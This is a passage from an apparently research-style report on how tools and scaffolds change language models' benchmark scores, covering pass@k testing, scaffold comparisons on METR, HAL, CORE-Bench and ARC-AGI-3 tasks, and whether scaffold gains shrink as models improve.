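
Researchers have since measured compute-equivalent gains by experiment, though mainly for changes to training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without improvements to the network and its training method. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined gain was a factor of 7.9. Improvements to training can therefore overlap heavily even when each one works on its own.

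Gundlach and colleagues also found that some gains depend on scale. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, which today's language models use, reduced the compute needed to reach a modest performance target by a factor of about 8, and a harder target by a factor of 29. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352, though the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Most other changes gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The study did not test scaffolds, so it doesn't show whether the gains from tools depend on scale.

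The choice of baseline can determine whether there is a trend. In one extrapolation, the compute-equivalent gain of a sequence of modern models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow when measured against ordinary Transformers. Similarly, a series of tool-using agents might show a growing advantage over a 2020 model without tools but a constant advantage over a standard agent.

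*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help only at larger scales, capability eventually stagnates when training compute is fixed, however many algorithms researchers invent. It also offers a more hopeful reading, in which developers found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up, and would find methods suited to fixed compute if they had to. Tools for a released model are a similar case, since the model's training compute no longer changes.

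A single factor can also mislead when applied to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, found that GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on maths and science tests. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast on three of its four measures. The factor of 10 accounts for the jump but not for the faster trend.

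Comparable evidence for agents is scarce. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* found no usable data on efficiency gains in agent benchmarks, even for SWE-bench, which has many submissions. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) measured the gain from tools directly in models that work with images, by subtracting accuracy without tools from accuracy with them throughout a reinforcement-learning run. The gain peaked at 6.4 percentage points early in training and later fell to 3.6, with no change in the size of the model. It may have fallen because the model had learned to do part of the tools' work itself.

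## Do tools unlock abilities a model already has, or supply ones it lacks?

A tool or scaffold unlocks an ability when it helps a model succeed more often at a task it could already do, and supplies one when it contributes something the model lacks. A model can learn to do a tool's work itself only if the work needs nothing from outside the model. The image models in *Tool-to-Self* may have learned to do their tool's work in this way. Training can teach a model to notice a small detail without enlarging the picture first, but it can't supply today's price for a seat from Boston to Denver.

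### What each kind of gain looks like

Output formatting is the clearest case of unlocking. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested models on HotpotQA in *Elicitation or Expansion?* One question asks which of two bands formed first. Qwen3-32B answered "Marcy Playground was formed first", and the standard scorer marked this wrong because the reference answer is only the band's name. Mismatches like this put Qwen3-32B below the smaller Qwen3-8B. The order reversed when Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences. A few lines of code that cut each sentence down to the answer would have raised the score without changing what the model knew.

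A search engine supplies facts. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compared models with and without tools and found the largest average gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On maths, tools could shorten the reasoning without necessarily improving the answer. A code interpreter supplies exact computation, such as checking ten million cases that no model could write out one by one. An account or an instrument supplies the ability to act. A model may know every step of booking a flight, but it can't book one without a login.

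The difference matters for forecasting because unlocked and supplied gains have different limits. A better prompt can unlock only what the model is already able to do, so its gains end once the model does all of that reliably. A supplied gain depends on the tool, so it can change while the model stays the same. It grows when a search index covers more documents or an airline opens its booking system to software, and it disappears when the tool's owner withdraws access. Aschenbrenner's term "unhobbling", taken strictly, covers only unlocked gains.

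### Testing with many attempts

To tell unlocked from supplied gains, a tester can take the tool away and give the model many attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual measure, pass@k. The tester runs a system n times on a task, counts the c successful runs, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures, so pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The tester then averages the result over all tasks. A system that succeeds in 2 of 64 runs has a pass@1 of 3%, a pass@10 of 29% and a pass@32 of 75%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives results that are too low on average.

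A system that succeeds more often on a single attempt can still solve fewer tasks when given many attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three tasks. One system solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first averages 53% and the second 13%. With 100 attempts per task, the first reaches only about 70%, because it still rarely solves the hardest task, while the second reaches more than 99%.

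If a model sometimes solves a task without the tool, the tool has made success more reliable but hasn't added an ability. If the model never succeeds without the tool and often succeeds with it, the tool has probably added one. This remains uncertain because a finite number of failures can't prove that an ability is absent. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all of 128 independent attempts about 28% of the time. If all 128 fail, the tester can rule out only success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A better prompt might raise a success rate from one in a million to one in two, and no practical number of attempts with the old prompt would have revealed the ability.

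Allowing many attempts can also make guessing look like ability. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, the model picks a diagnosis from a fixed list. Random guessing would find the right diagnosis in 17% of cases within 4 attempts, 31% within 8, and 95% within 64. The study's systems also scored about 95% with 64 attempts.

The attempts must also be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against treating the test cases for one submitted program as separate attempts. Attempts would not be independent either if an agent carried notes from one run to the next.

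Finally, pass@k classifies a gain by its effect, regardless of whether the model or the tool did the work. Suppose a model multiplies large numbers correctly half the time by itself and every time with a calculator. Pass@k would count this only as a gain in reliability, even though the calculator does the arithmetic. A weaker model that can set up the multiplication but gets the answer right only one time in ten would also reach 100% with the calculator, which shows that the calculator is supplying the arithmetic.

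### What optimised scaffolds added

Kim and colleagues used pass@k to find out what a better scaffold adds. They had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of a fixed model and kept the version that scored best on validation tasks. They compared this system with the same model in its original scaffold and with a stronger reference in that original scaffold, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort.

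In LawBench, one of the benchmarks, models must identify which criminal charges apply to a case. The table shows how two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, performed on 100 cases.

| System | Solved on one attempt (average) | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, original scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| 20B, optimised scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
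| 120B, original scaffold (reference) | 28.0% | 60% |
| 120B, optimised scaffold | 38.7% | 59% |

The optimised 20B system led the 120B reference by 16 points on a single attempt. The reference overtook it at 11 attempts and led by 4 points at 64.

On LawBench, the optimised scaffold unlocked much more than it added. The 20B model's single-attempt score rose by 25.1 points, of which 21.0 came from 49 tasks that it had solved at least once with the original scaffold. It also solved 7 tasks that it had never solved with the original scaffold, but failed 4 that it had. The net gain of 3 tasks could easily be chance, and it disappeared when the scaffold prepared its notes from the labelled examples once and reused them, although the single-attempt score hardly changed. The original scaffold's 53% at 64 attempts is a rough ceiling for unlocking, and the optimised scaffold closed about three-quarters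 of the gap between the original single-attempt score of 19% and that ceiling.

The results were different where the model had to search for information. One HotpotQA question depends on a short article about the film producer George Litto. The original scaffold's second search query restated the question, and it never retrieved the article in 128 runs. The optimised scaffold searched instead for the item identified by the first search, retrieved the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122. Both scaffolds used the same model and search engine, but the search engine supplied the fact only when the query was suitable. Repeating the original scaffold's query any number of times would not have helped.

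The selected scaffolds were weaker on hard tasks than their average scores suggested. None beat the stronger reference at any number of attempts on the hard questions in HotpotQA, or on the hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Qwen3-8B solved 71% of the hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts with its original scaffold and 71% to 73% with an optimised one, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78%. When Kim and colleagues repeated the optimisation with more hard questions, the single-attempt score rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the reference's 59.5%, but the share of questions solved at least once stayed at 73%.

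That coverage gap may be only two questions, because the percentages are consistent with a hard subset of 41 questions. On hard AppWorld tasks, the optimised scaffolds did raise coverage, from 83% to between 89% and 92%, but at best they equalled the reference. Across all HotpotQA questions, including easy ones, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised scaffold outperformed the 120B reference at 128 attempts, 89% to 85%.

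Kim and colleagues selected scaffolds by average score, which probably favoured unlocking existing abilities over supplying new ones. A scaffold that occasionally solved a new task had little advantage over one that repeated old successes. In one set of candidates, the scaffold with the best single-attempt score wasn't the one that solved the most tasks overall. A search that rewarded solutions to previously unsolved tasks might have found more such solutions.

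An optimised scaffold can also reduce what a model can do. When Kim and colleagues applied the scaffold they had optimised on LawBench and two other datasets to three new classification tasks, coverage at 64 attempts fell by 6 to 11 points. On one of these tasks, the scaffold allowed several labels per answer when only one could be correct.

### A proof that tools extend reach

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue mathematically that tools can do more than raise reliability. They start from a theory that reinforcement learning on text changes only the probabilities of reasoning paths that a model could already produce. They then ask whether a tool adds new paths. Since language models give almost any string of text some tiny probability, they count only paths with a probability of at least some threshold ε.

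Suppose a solution requires m unpredictable random bits, which a tool can return in one call, and a model with the tool follows the correct path with probability p. Without the tool, the model must guess the bits, so its probability of success is p × 2^−m, or about a millionth of p for 20 bits. If the threshold ε is set between these two probabilities, the path is within the model's reach only with the tool.

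A second argument is that a program can be much shorter than the steps it carries out. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while the tokens needed to write out every check grow in proportion to the count. Whatever the limit on text length, a large enough problem will exceed it when written out, but the program will still fit.

Both arguments depend on assumptions that real tasks may not meet:

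- The required output has no shortcut. A program can add the integers from 1 to ten million in a loop, but a model without tools can use the formula N(N+1)/2. Lin and Xu's length argument shows that the written-out loop is out of reach, which doesn't mean the problem is.
- The model already knows when to call the tool and what to send it, so that p is not negligible.
- Offering the tool costs nothing, because the model can always decline to use it. In practice the tool may draw the model away from text solutions that used to work, and some of them may fall below ε.

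The theorems also show only that suitable problems exist, and give no estimate of how common they are.

The argument that tools supply missing abilities is stronger for facts, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact that it has never seen. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store, while a model that looks facts up has no such limit. A later version of the paper, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, adds that in controlled experiments, models with tools consistently beat models that memorised the facts. *T1* (2025) makes a similar argument about checking sums. To memorise every sum of numbers up to M, a model must store an amount of information that grows at least as fast as M³, and a calculator reduces that amount to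 zero. But a model that has learned how to add doesn't need to memorise the sums either.

Lin and Xu tested their claim on maths by training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning to use Python, then comparing it with the plain model on 512 difficult competition problems. On a single attempt, the model with Python solved 51% and the plain model 36%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, they solved 82% and 68%. Of the 512 problems, the model with Python solved 15.4% that the plain model never solved, and the plain model solved 1.8% that the model with Python never solved. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model with Python led by about 9 points at 256 attempts.

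Python's lead in log-odds grew slightly, from 0.63 at 1 attempt to 0.75 at 256, which suggests that Python added something that repeated sampling could not replace. On LawBench, by contrast, the optimised scaffold's lead over the original shrank from 1.22 at 1 attempt to 0.12 at 64.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of Python, however. The model with Python had also trained on 10,000 maths problems, and the plain model had not. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version on the same problems, but they used the plain model for the comparison over many attempts. Both models also had to finish within 16,384 tokens, and a higher limit might have helped the plain model more.

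### Tool calls that add little

A tool call in a successful run doesn't prove that the tool mattered. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open-source agents that write code to process images and do calculations. In one case, an agent had to say what a glove in a photograph was made of. It ran code that only displayed the same photograph again, then answered.

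The researchers ran each agent with its tools and then with an instruction not to use them. They also trained a separate model to reason only in text. At least one of the two, the agent without tools or the text-only model, solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. DeepEyesV2's tool calls corrected a wrong answer from its run without tools 9.3% of the time and made a right one wrong 9.4% of the time. Many of these calls reworked an image that the model could already see, so they could add little information. The result is therefore weak evidence about search engines, which bring in new information.

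How much ability a tool supplies can also depend on how the task is presented. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 model on grid puzzles. Python helped substantially when the puzzles came as images, probably because o3 could call computer-vision libraries. When the puzzles came as text, extra reasoning effort helped more than Python did.

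### Supplied tools still need a capable model

Lin and Xu use p for the chance that a model makes the right call and uses the result. When p is low, a supplied tool may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, working on a competition maths problem with a Python interpreter, a kind of tool it had little training with. The model followed an inefficient path to a wrong answer because it failed to work out what to compute, even though the interpreter could do exact computation.

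Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts an agent gets and the number of searches allowed in each. The number of searches matters when one search depends on the result of another. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to identify the director and then look that person up. Unless the model already knows the name, many attempts with one search each can't replace a second search.

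On questions that needed two independent searches, every version of a 7-billion-parameter model scored near zero without the search tool, and scores levelled off after one or two searches, so the tool supplied most of that performance. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the original model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved 81 with the same search engine, while a version trained to imitate expert searches solved only 73.

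Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is weak. After training, the model could answer five new questions and could no longer answer one. On a control set of maths problems without tools, where training made no overall difference, it still gained three and lost three. Their analysis also suggests that training mainly shifted the model towards strategies it already had, which is closer to unlocking. The search engine supplied the facts, and training may have unlocked the model's ability to use them better.

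Because the gains from abilities a tool supplies also depend on the model, they are harder to date. If a tool arrives before models can use it well, its benefit appears only when a more capable model comes out. On a chart of scores by release date, the whole gain will then look like progress in the model, even though the new model needed the tool to achieve it.

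## How far do tools and scaffolds move the scores of current models?

Some recent experiments that changed only a model's scaffold found no detectable difference in its score, while others found that the score nearly doubled. Almost all of these experiments compared one working scaffold with another, rather than a model with tools and the same model without them.

### Comparisons with the model held fixed

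In February 2026, METR compared its simple default scaffolds with the coding agents that developers sell, and found no significant difference in time horizon for either of the two models it tested. Sceptics had suspected that the default scaffolds understate what models can do in those agents. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain ReAct loop and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. It compared the horizons by bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and recalculates the horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in about half of the samples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better.

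Two setups can tie on time horizon even when one performs usefully better than the other. If success falls with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 (a β of about 0.6), doubling the time horizon corresponds to an increase of only 0.4 in the log-odds of success, which would raise a benchmark score from 50% to 60%.

CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, gave a very different answer. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many models in common scaffolds, had tested Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then found that the model did far better in Claude Code. The team checked his result and published it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, with figures for three other models:

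| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +1.6 |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below the older Opus 4.1 with the CORE-Agent scaffold, but about 36 points above it with Claude Code. A forecaster who followed only the CORE-Agent scores would have concluded that Anthropic's best models were getting worse at the tasks being tested.

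Carlini also found grading errors. Some answers failed because of tiny rounding differences, and some questions had more than one valid reading. The team accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth that was impossible because a dataset had gone offline. These corrections raised the score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, an increase of 1.7 in log-odds, slightly more than the increase from changing the scaffold. The 42% score predates the corrections, so it is comparable only with the 78%.

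Studies of coding and office work have mostly found smaller gaps. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

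*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points.

The most widely reported gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard scaffold and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter scaffold, at different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At low effort, they were 17.5% and 98.0%.

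Neither scaffold gave Astra a code interpreter or a search engine. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The 99.9% run, with the Provider Adapter, cost about $18,800, while the 62.7% run, with the Standard scaffold, cost $26,100.

### Measuring cost instead of accuracy

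The strongest evidence for large scaffold effects comes from *Just a Wrapper?*, an analysis of HAL's data by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. It compares the log-odds of each score with the cost of the run for 18 models on eight benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy about 100-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a change would equal roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

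Part of that factor may come from changing the model. The comparison uses the cheapest way to reach each accuracy in each scaffold, and a good scaffold may let a cheap model match an expensive one. HAL's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), found that its general-purpose scaffold cost less than a specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons with the same model. A specialised scaffold can therefore cost more per run and still be the cheaper way to reach a given accuracy. The paper's example of a ninefold cost difference for two points of accuracy also changes both the model and the scaffold, since it compares GPT-5 in one web-browsing scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 in another.

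Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in HAL's scores than models do. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the model or the scaffold as a predictor. Adding the scaffold improved the predictions more.

Several features of this test favour scaffolds. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so their estimates were fitted to that benchmark, while each model got a single estimate for all eight. A model that is good at coding and poor at browsing would look average at both. Holding cost constant may also remove some of the models' contribution, because prices per token differ greatly between models and partly reflect their strength.

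The result also depends on HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the baseline for most of the comparisons. In that scaffold, the model takes every action, including web searches, by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a baseline without tools would have made the other scaffolds look far better. By the same logic, a stronger baseline would have made them look worse. On a small version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 scored 12% in the general-purpose scaffold and 46% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for software repair. How much of that 34-point gap is due to SWE-agent depends on whether 12% fairly represents GPT-5's performance with ordinary tools.

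### What explains the disagreement

How much a scaffold raises scores depends largely on how weak the baseline is. The table orders results by how much the simpler scaffold leaves out, and adds two further tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) changed how GPT-5.6 Sol retains its earlier moves. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a deliberately minimal scaffold with a full one.

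| Test and model | What the simpler scaffold lacks | Effect of the fuller scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 | Subagents and elaborate prompts | None detectable |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | Retries, checks on results, compressed context | +8.5 to +13 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | Past reasoning and older moves | 13.3% to 38.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra at low effort | Past reasoning and compressed history | 17.5% to 98.0% |

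OpenAI explains the third row. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history roughly tripled the score and cut the output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later saw the same pattern in its own tests of Astra. These gains come mostly from removing a handicap, so later scaffolds can't repeat them.

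Training may adapt a model to its developer's scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The HAL team suggests that Anthropic tuned its Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code. That can't fully explain the CORE-Bench results, because the earlier Sonnet 4 gained 14 points there too. The team also suggests that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

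A developer's own scaffold also doesn't always give its models their highest scores. Yao and colleagues found that Codex ranked sixth of the seven scaffolds for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra on the general tasks, but first for both on 26 tasks that involved images or other media. METR tested Codex with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for that scaffold, but doubts that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon.

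A model can also fit a scaffold poorly because of one detail. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1% in the scaffold OpenCode and 25.9% in Goose. Goose has no function for reading text files, so a model has to read them through the command line. Other models worked this out, but in 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to functions that Goose doesn't offer, mostly to read files. Even after it got the information, it sometimes kept reconsidering details and never wrote a plan.

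The kind of task matters because developers design products such as Claude Code for people who check in as the agent works, whereas METR's tasks run without a user. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to make further changes, although no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its four-step plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. Both might have done better with a user to redirect them.

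Larger token budgets and higher spending don't reliably improve scores. METR gave each model the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. It worried that Claude Code might need more, but raising its budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot scaffold cost nearly three times as much per task as OpenClaw but fully completed fewer tasks (25% versus 31%).

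The scoring rule can change the size of the effect. For GLM-5.3, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 8.5 points in average score and by 13.5 points in the share of tasks fully completed. Evaluation errors can also produce false differences. METR had to re-score some Claude Code and Codex runs because its software rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces. In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues discarded one customer-service scaffold after finding that its built-in examples included questions from the test.

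Scores from small tests are noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and the largest difference between scaffolds for one model was 27 points, or four tasks. Rerunning the same model with the same scaffold changed the score by two tasks. Yao and colleagues used far more tasks but ran each combination only once. When they picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks and tested that choice on the rest, the average score was within 0.14 points of the average with a single shared scaffold. The share of fully completed tasks rose by about 2.6 points.

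### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that when leading models of similar strength work on long tasks, their reliability often depends mainly on the scaffold. A model receives only the information the scaffold gives it, including any record of earlier calls, and it can correct a mistake only if the scaffold returns evidence of it. They conclude that a better model cannot make up for missing feedback.

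To test the claim, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software-repair tasks, twice each. The average variance in scores was 18.5 when only the scaffold changed and 2.4 when only the model changed, a ratio of 7.8. Changing the scaffold also reversed the order of two models in six of the nine comparisons between a pair of models across a pair of scaffolds.

The study's design makes a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard, which keeps the variance across models small. They also included a minimal scaffold with no retries, checks or error recovery, and excluding that scaffold lowers the ratio to about 3.3. The reversals are weak evidence, because six is the maximum for a grid of this size and three random rankings would produce six about 47% of the time.

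Zhang and colleagues also say their claim would be refuted if the model mattered more than the scaffold in a grid of long tasks and comparable models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) comes close to showing this. It fitted scores from eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks, and the range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the scaffold effects. But the eight models may be too unequal in strength to count as comparable.

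The scores published by Yao and colleagues make it possible to check that reply. Applying the same calculation to their 274 tasks gives these variances, in squared percentage points:

| Models and scaffolds included | Across scaffolds | Across models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.5 |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Also without Nanobot, the weakest scaffold | 2.7 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

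Across all ten models, the choice of model matters about twice as much as the choice of scaffold. Without the two weakest models, the variance due to each is about equal, and removing the weakest scaffold as well puts the model ahead again. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proves that unusually good or bad pairings of a model and a scaffold add equally to both variances. Which variance is larger therefore depends only on how much the models differ on average and how much the scaffolds do, and both depend on which models and scaffolds the experimenter chooses.

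The claim is therefore false in general, though it can hold when the models being compared are nearly equal in strength and at least one scaffold lacks something basic. A forecast over several years compares models far apart in strength, so it falls outside the conditions that Zhang and colleagues set. METR's result also counts against the argument that long tasks need an elaborate scaffold, because Opus 4.5 did as well in a simple loop as in Claude Code.

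Changing the scaffold can still change how models rank. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found only a 58% chance that two models would keep their order when the scaffold changed, where 50% would mean the rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order largely stayed the same.

### The case for disclosing scaffolds

When OpenAI launched Astra, news coverage widely compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own earlier report and gave Astra's score as 62.7% on the Standard scaffold, which Sol had used. The gap between the models is still very large, at 55 points, but the change of scaffold accounts for the other 37 of the apparent 92.

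Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" that describes the agent's tools, memory, control loop, limits, checks, logs and permissions. For comparisons between models, they would accept either a single shared scaffold or a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds. The HAL team also asks developers to disclose their scaffolds, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores for each model.

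Giving every model the same scaffold can produce misleading rankings, though it would make much of this documentation unnecessary. With CORE-Agent, a shared scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4.1. Gundlach and colleagues suggest choosing scaffolds by purpose. To predict what users will get, a tester should use the scaffold those users will have. To find the most a model can do, the tester should try several scaffolds and report the best result.

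Even if developers disclose their scaffolds honestly, they can still try many and publish only the highest score, a problem that Zhang and colleagues leave open. Publishing a scaffold's full code may also help people who misuse or steal models. Gundlach and colleagues think a powerful scaffold that works with many models may need protection much as model weights do. A list of settings reveals less than the code, and it would have been enough to expose the mismatch in the Astra comparison.

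## Does the gain shrink, hold or grow as models improve?

A stronger model plans, checks its work and recovers from errors with less help, so a scaffold that does these things for it should add less as models improve, which would make d negative in the equation for tool gains. But a stronger model can also make better use of its tools, which would make d positive. Several studies published in 2026 varied both model strength and scaffold, so we can see which effect is larger.

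### Repairing code and building whole programs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, from weak to strong, in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. OpenCode is a full coding product with its own file tools and handling of long histories.

Before running their own tests, they compared scores on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table gives each model's score with mini-SWE-agent and the points that three fuller scaffolds added.

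| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| SWE-agent | +9.6 | +4.1 | not listed |
| OpenHands | +13.6 | +5.5 | not listed |
| "Tools" | +10.4 | +7.5 | +5.6 |

Every gain shrinks as the model improves, even when measured in log-odds, which avoid the compression of percentages near 100%. The OpenHands gain falls from 0.57 to 0.25 and the SWE-agent gain from 0.39 to 0.18. The "Tools" gain falls more slowly, from 0.43 to 0.35 and then 0.27.

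However, the three rows are not independent evidence, because all three gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are measured from the same 52.8%. If that one run of mini-SWE-agent scored low by chance, all three gains are too high. The remaining OpenHands gain for Claude 4 Sonnet is 27 tasks out of 500, the same as the median difference between repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model.

Hu and colleagues then tested their ten models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which agents repair reported faults in existing code. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from about 6 points for Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, to 2.67 points for Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. That change of about ten tasks could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, only a little and helped those in the middle more. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% with OpenCode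 and 33.7% without it, a difference of two tasks. Both scores are far below 100%, so a ceiling on scores cannot explain why the gain nearly disappeared.

R1 may have gained so little because it made few tool calls. It made about 8 per task in OpenCode, half as many as in the simpler scaffold, while V4-Pro made 70. Hu and colleagues infer that a model must be strong enough to use a complex scaffold well, and that beyond some higher level it no longer needs one. Token use can still differ between scaffolds after accuracy has converged. V4-Pro took in 37% fewer tokens per task with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, but Qwen3.7-Max took in almost twice as many.

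The pattern reversed on less routine work. In ProgramBench, an agent can run an existing program and must rebuild it from scratch. Its score is the share of tests the new version passes. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code repositories to complete varied jobs, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in one family and the mid-ranked DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other.

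Switching to the OpenCode scaffold raised Qwen3.7-Max from 42.9% to 51.7% and V4-Pro from 45.1% to 52.5% on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In log-odds, the same change raised V4-Pro's score by 0.29 on these whole-program tasks and by 0.03 on repairs.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. Repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and usually touch a few files, while a ProgramBench task can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Developers may also have trained recent models on tasks like those in SWE-bench, which would have taught them the routine that a scaffold used to enforce. If difficulty is the reason, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should last until models are much stronger, but if training is the reason, it could disappear as soon as developers train on such tasks.

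Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about the models as people use them. All ten models ran with reasoning turned off. Hu and colleagues also cut ProgramBench's step limit from 1,000 to 300, which may have favoured OpenCode, because models in OpenCode often make several tool calls in one step.

### A preregistered test on general questions

Starace recorded his predictions before collecting data on GAIA. He tested five models with three scaffolds on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, one model call plans, another acts and a third reviews the answer. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

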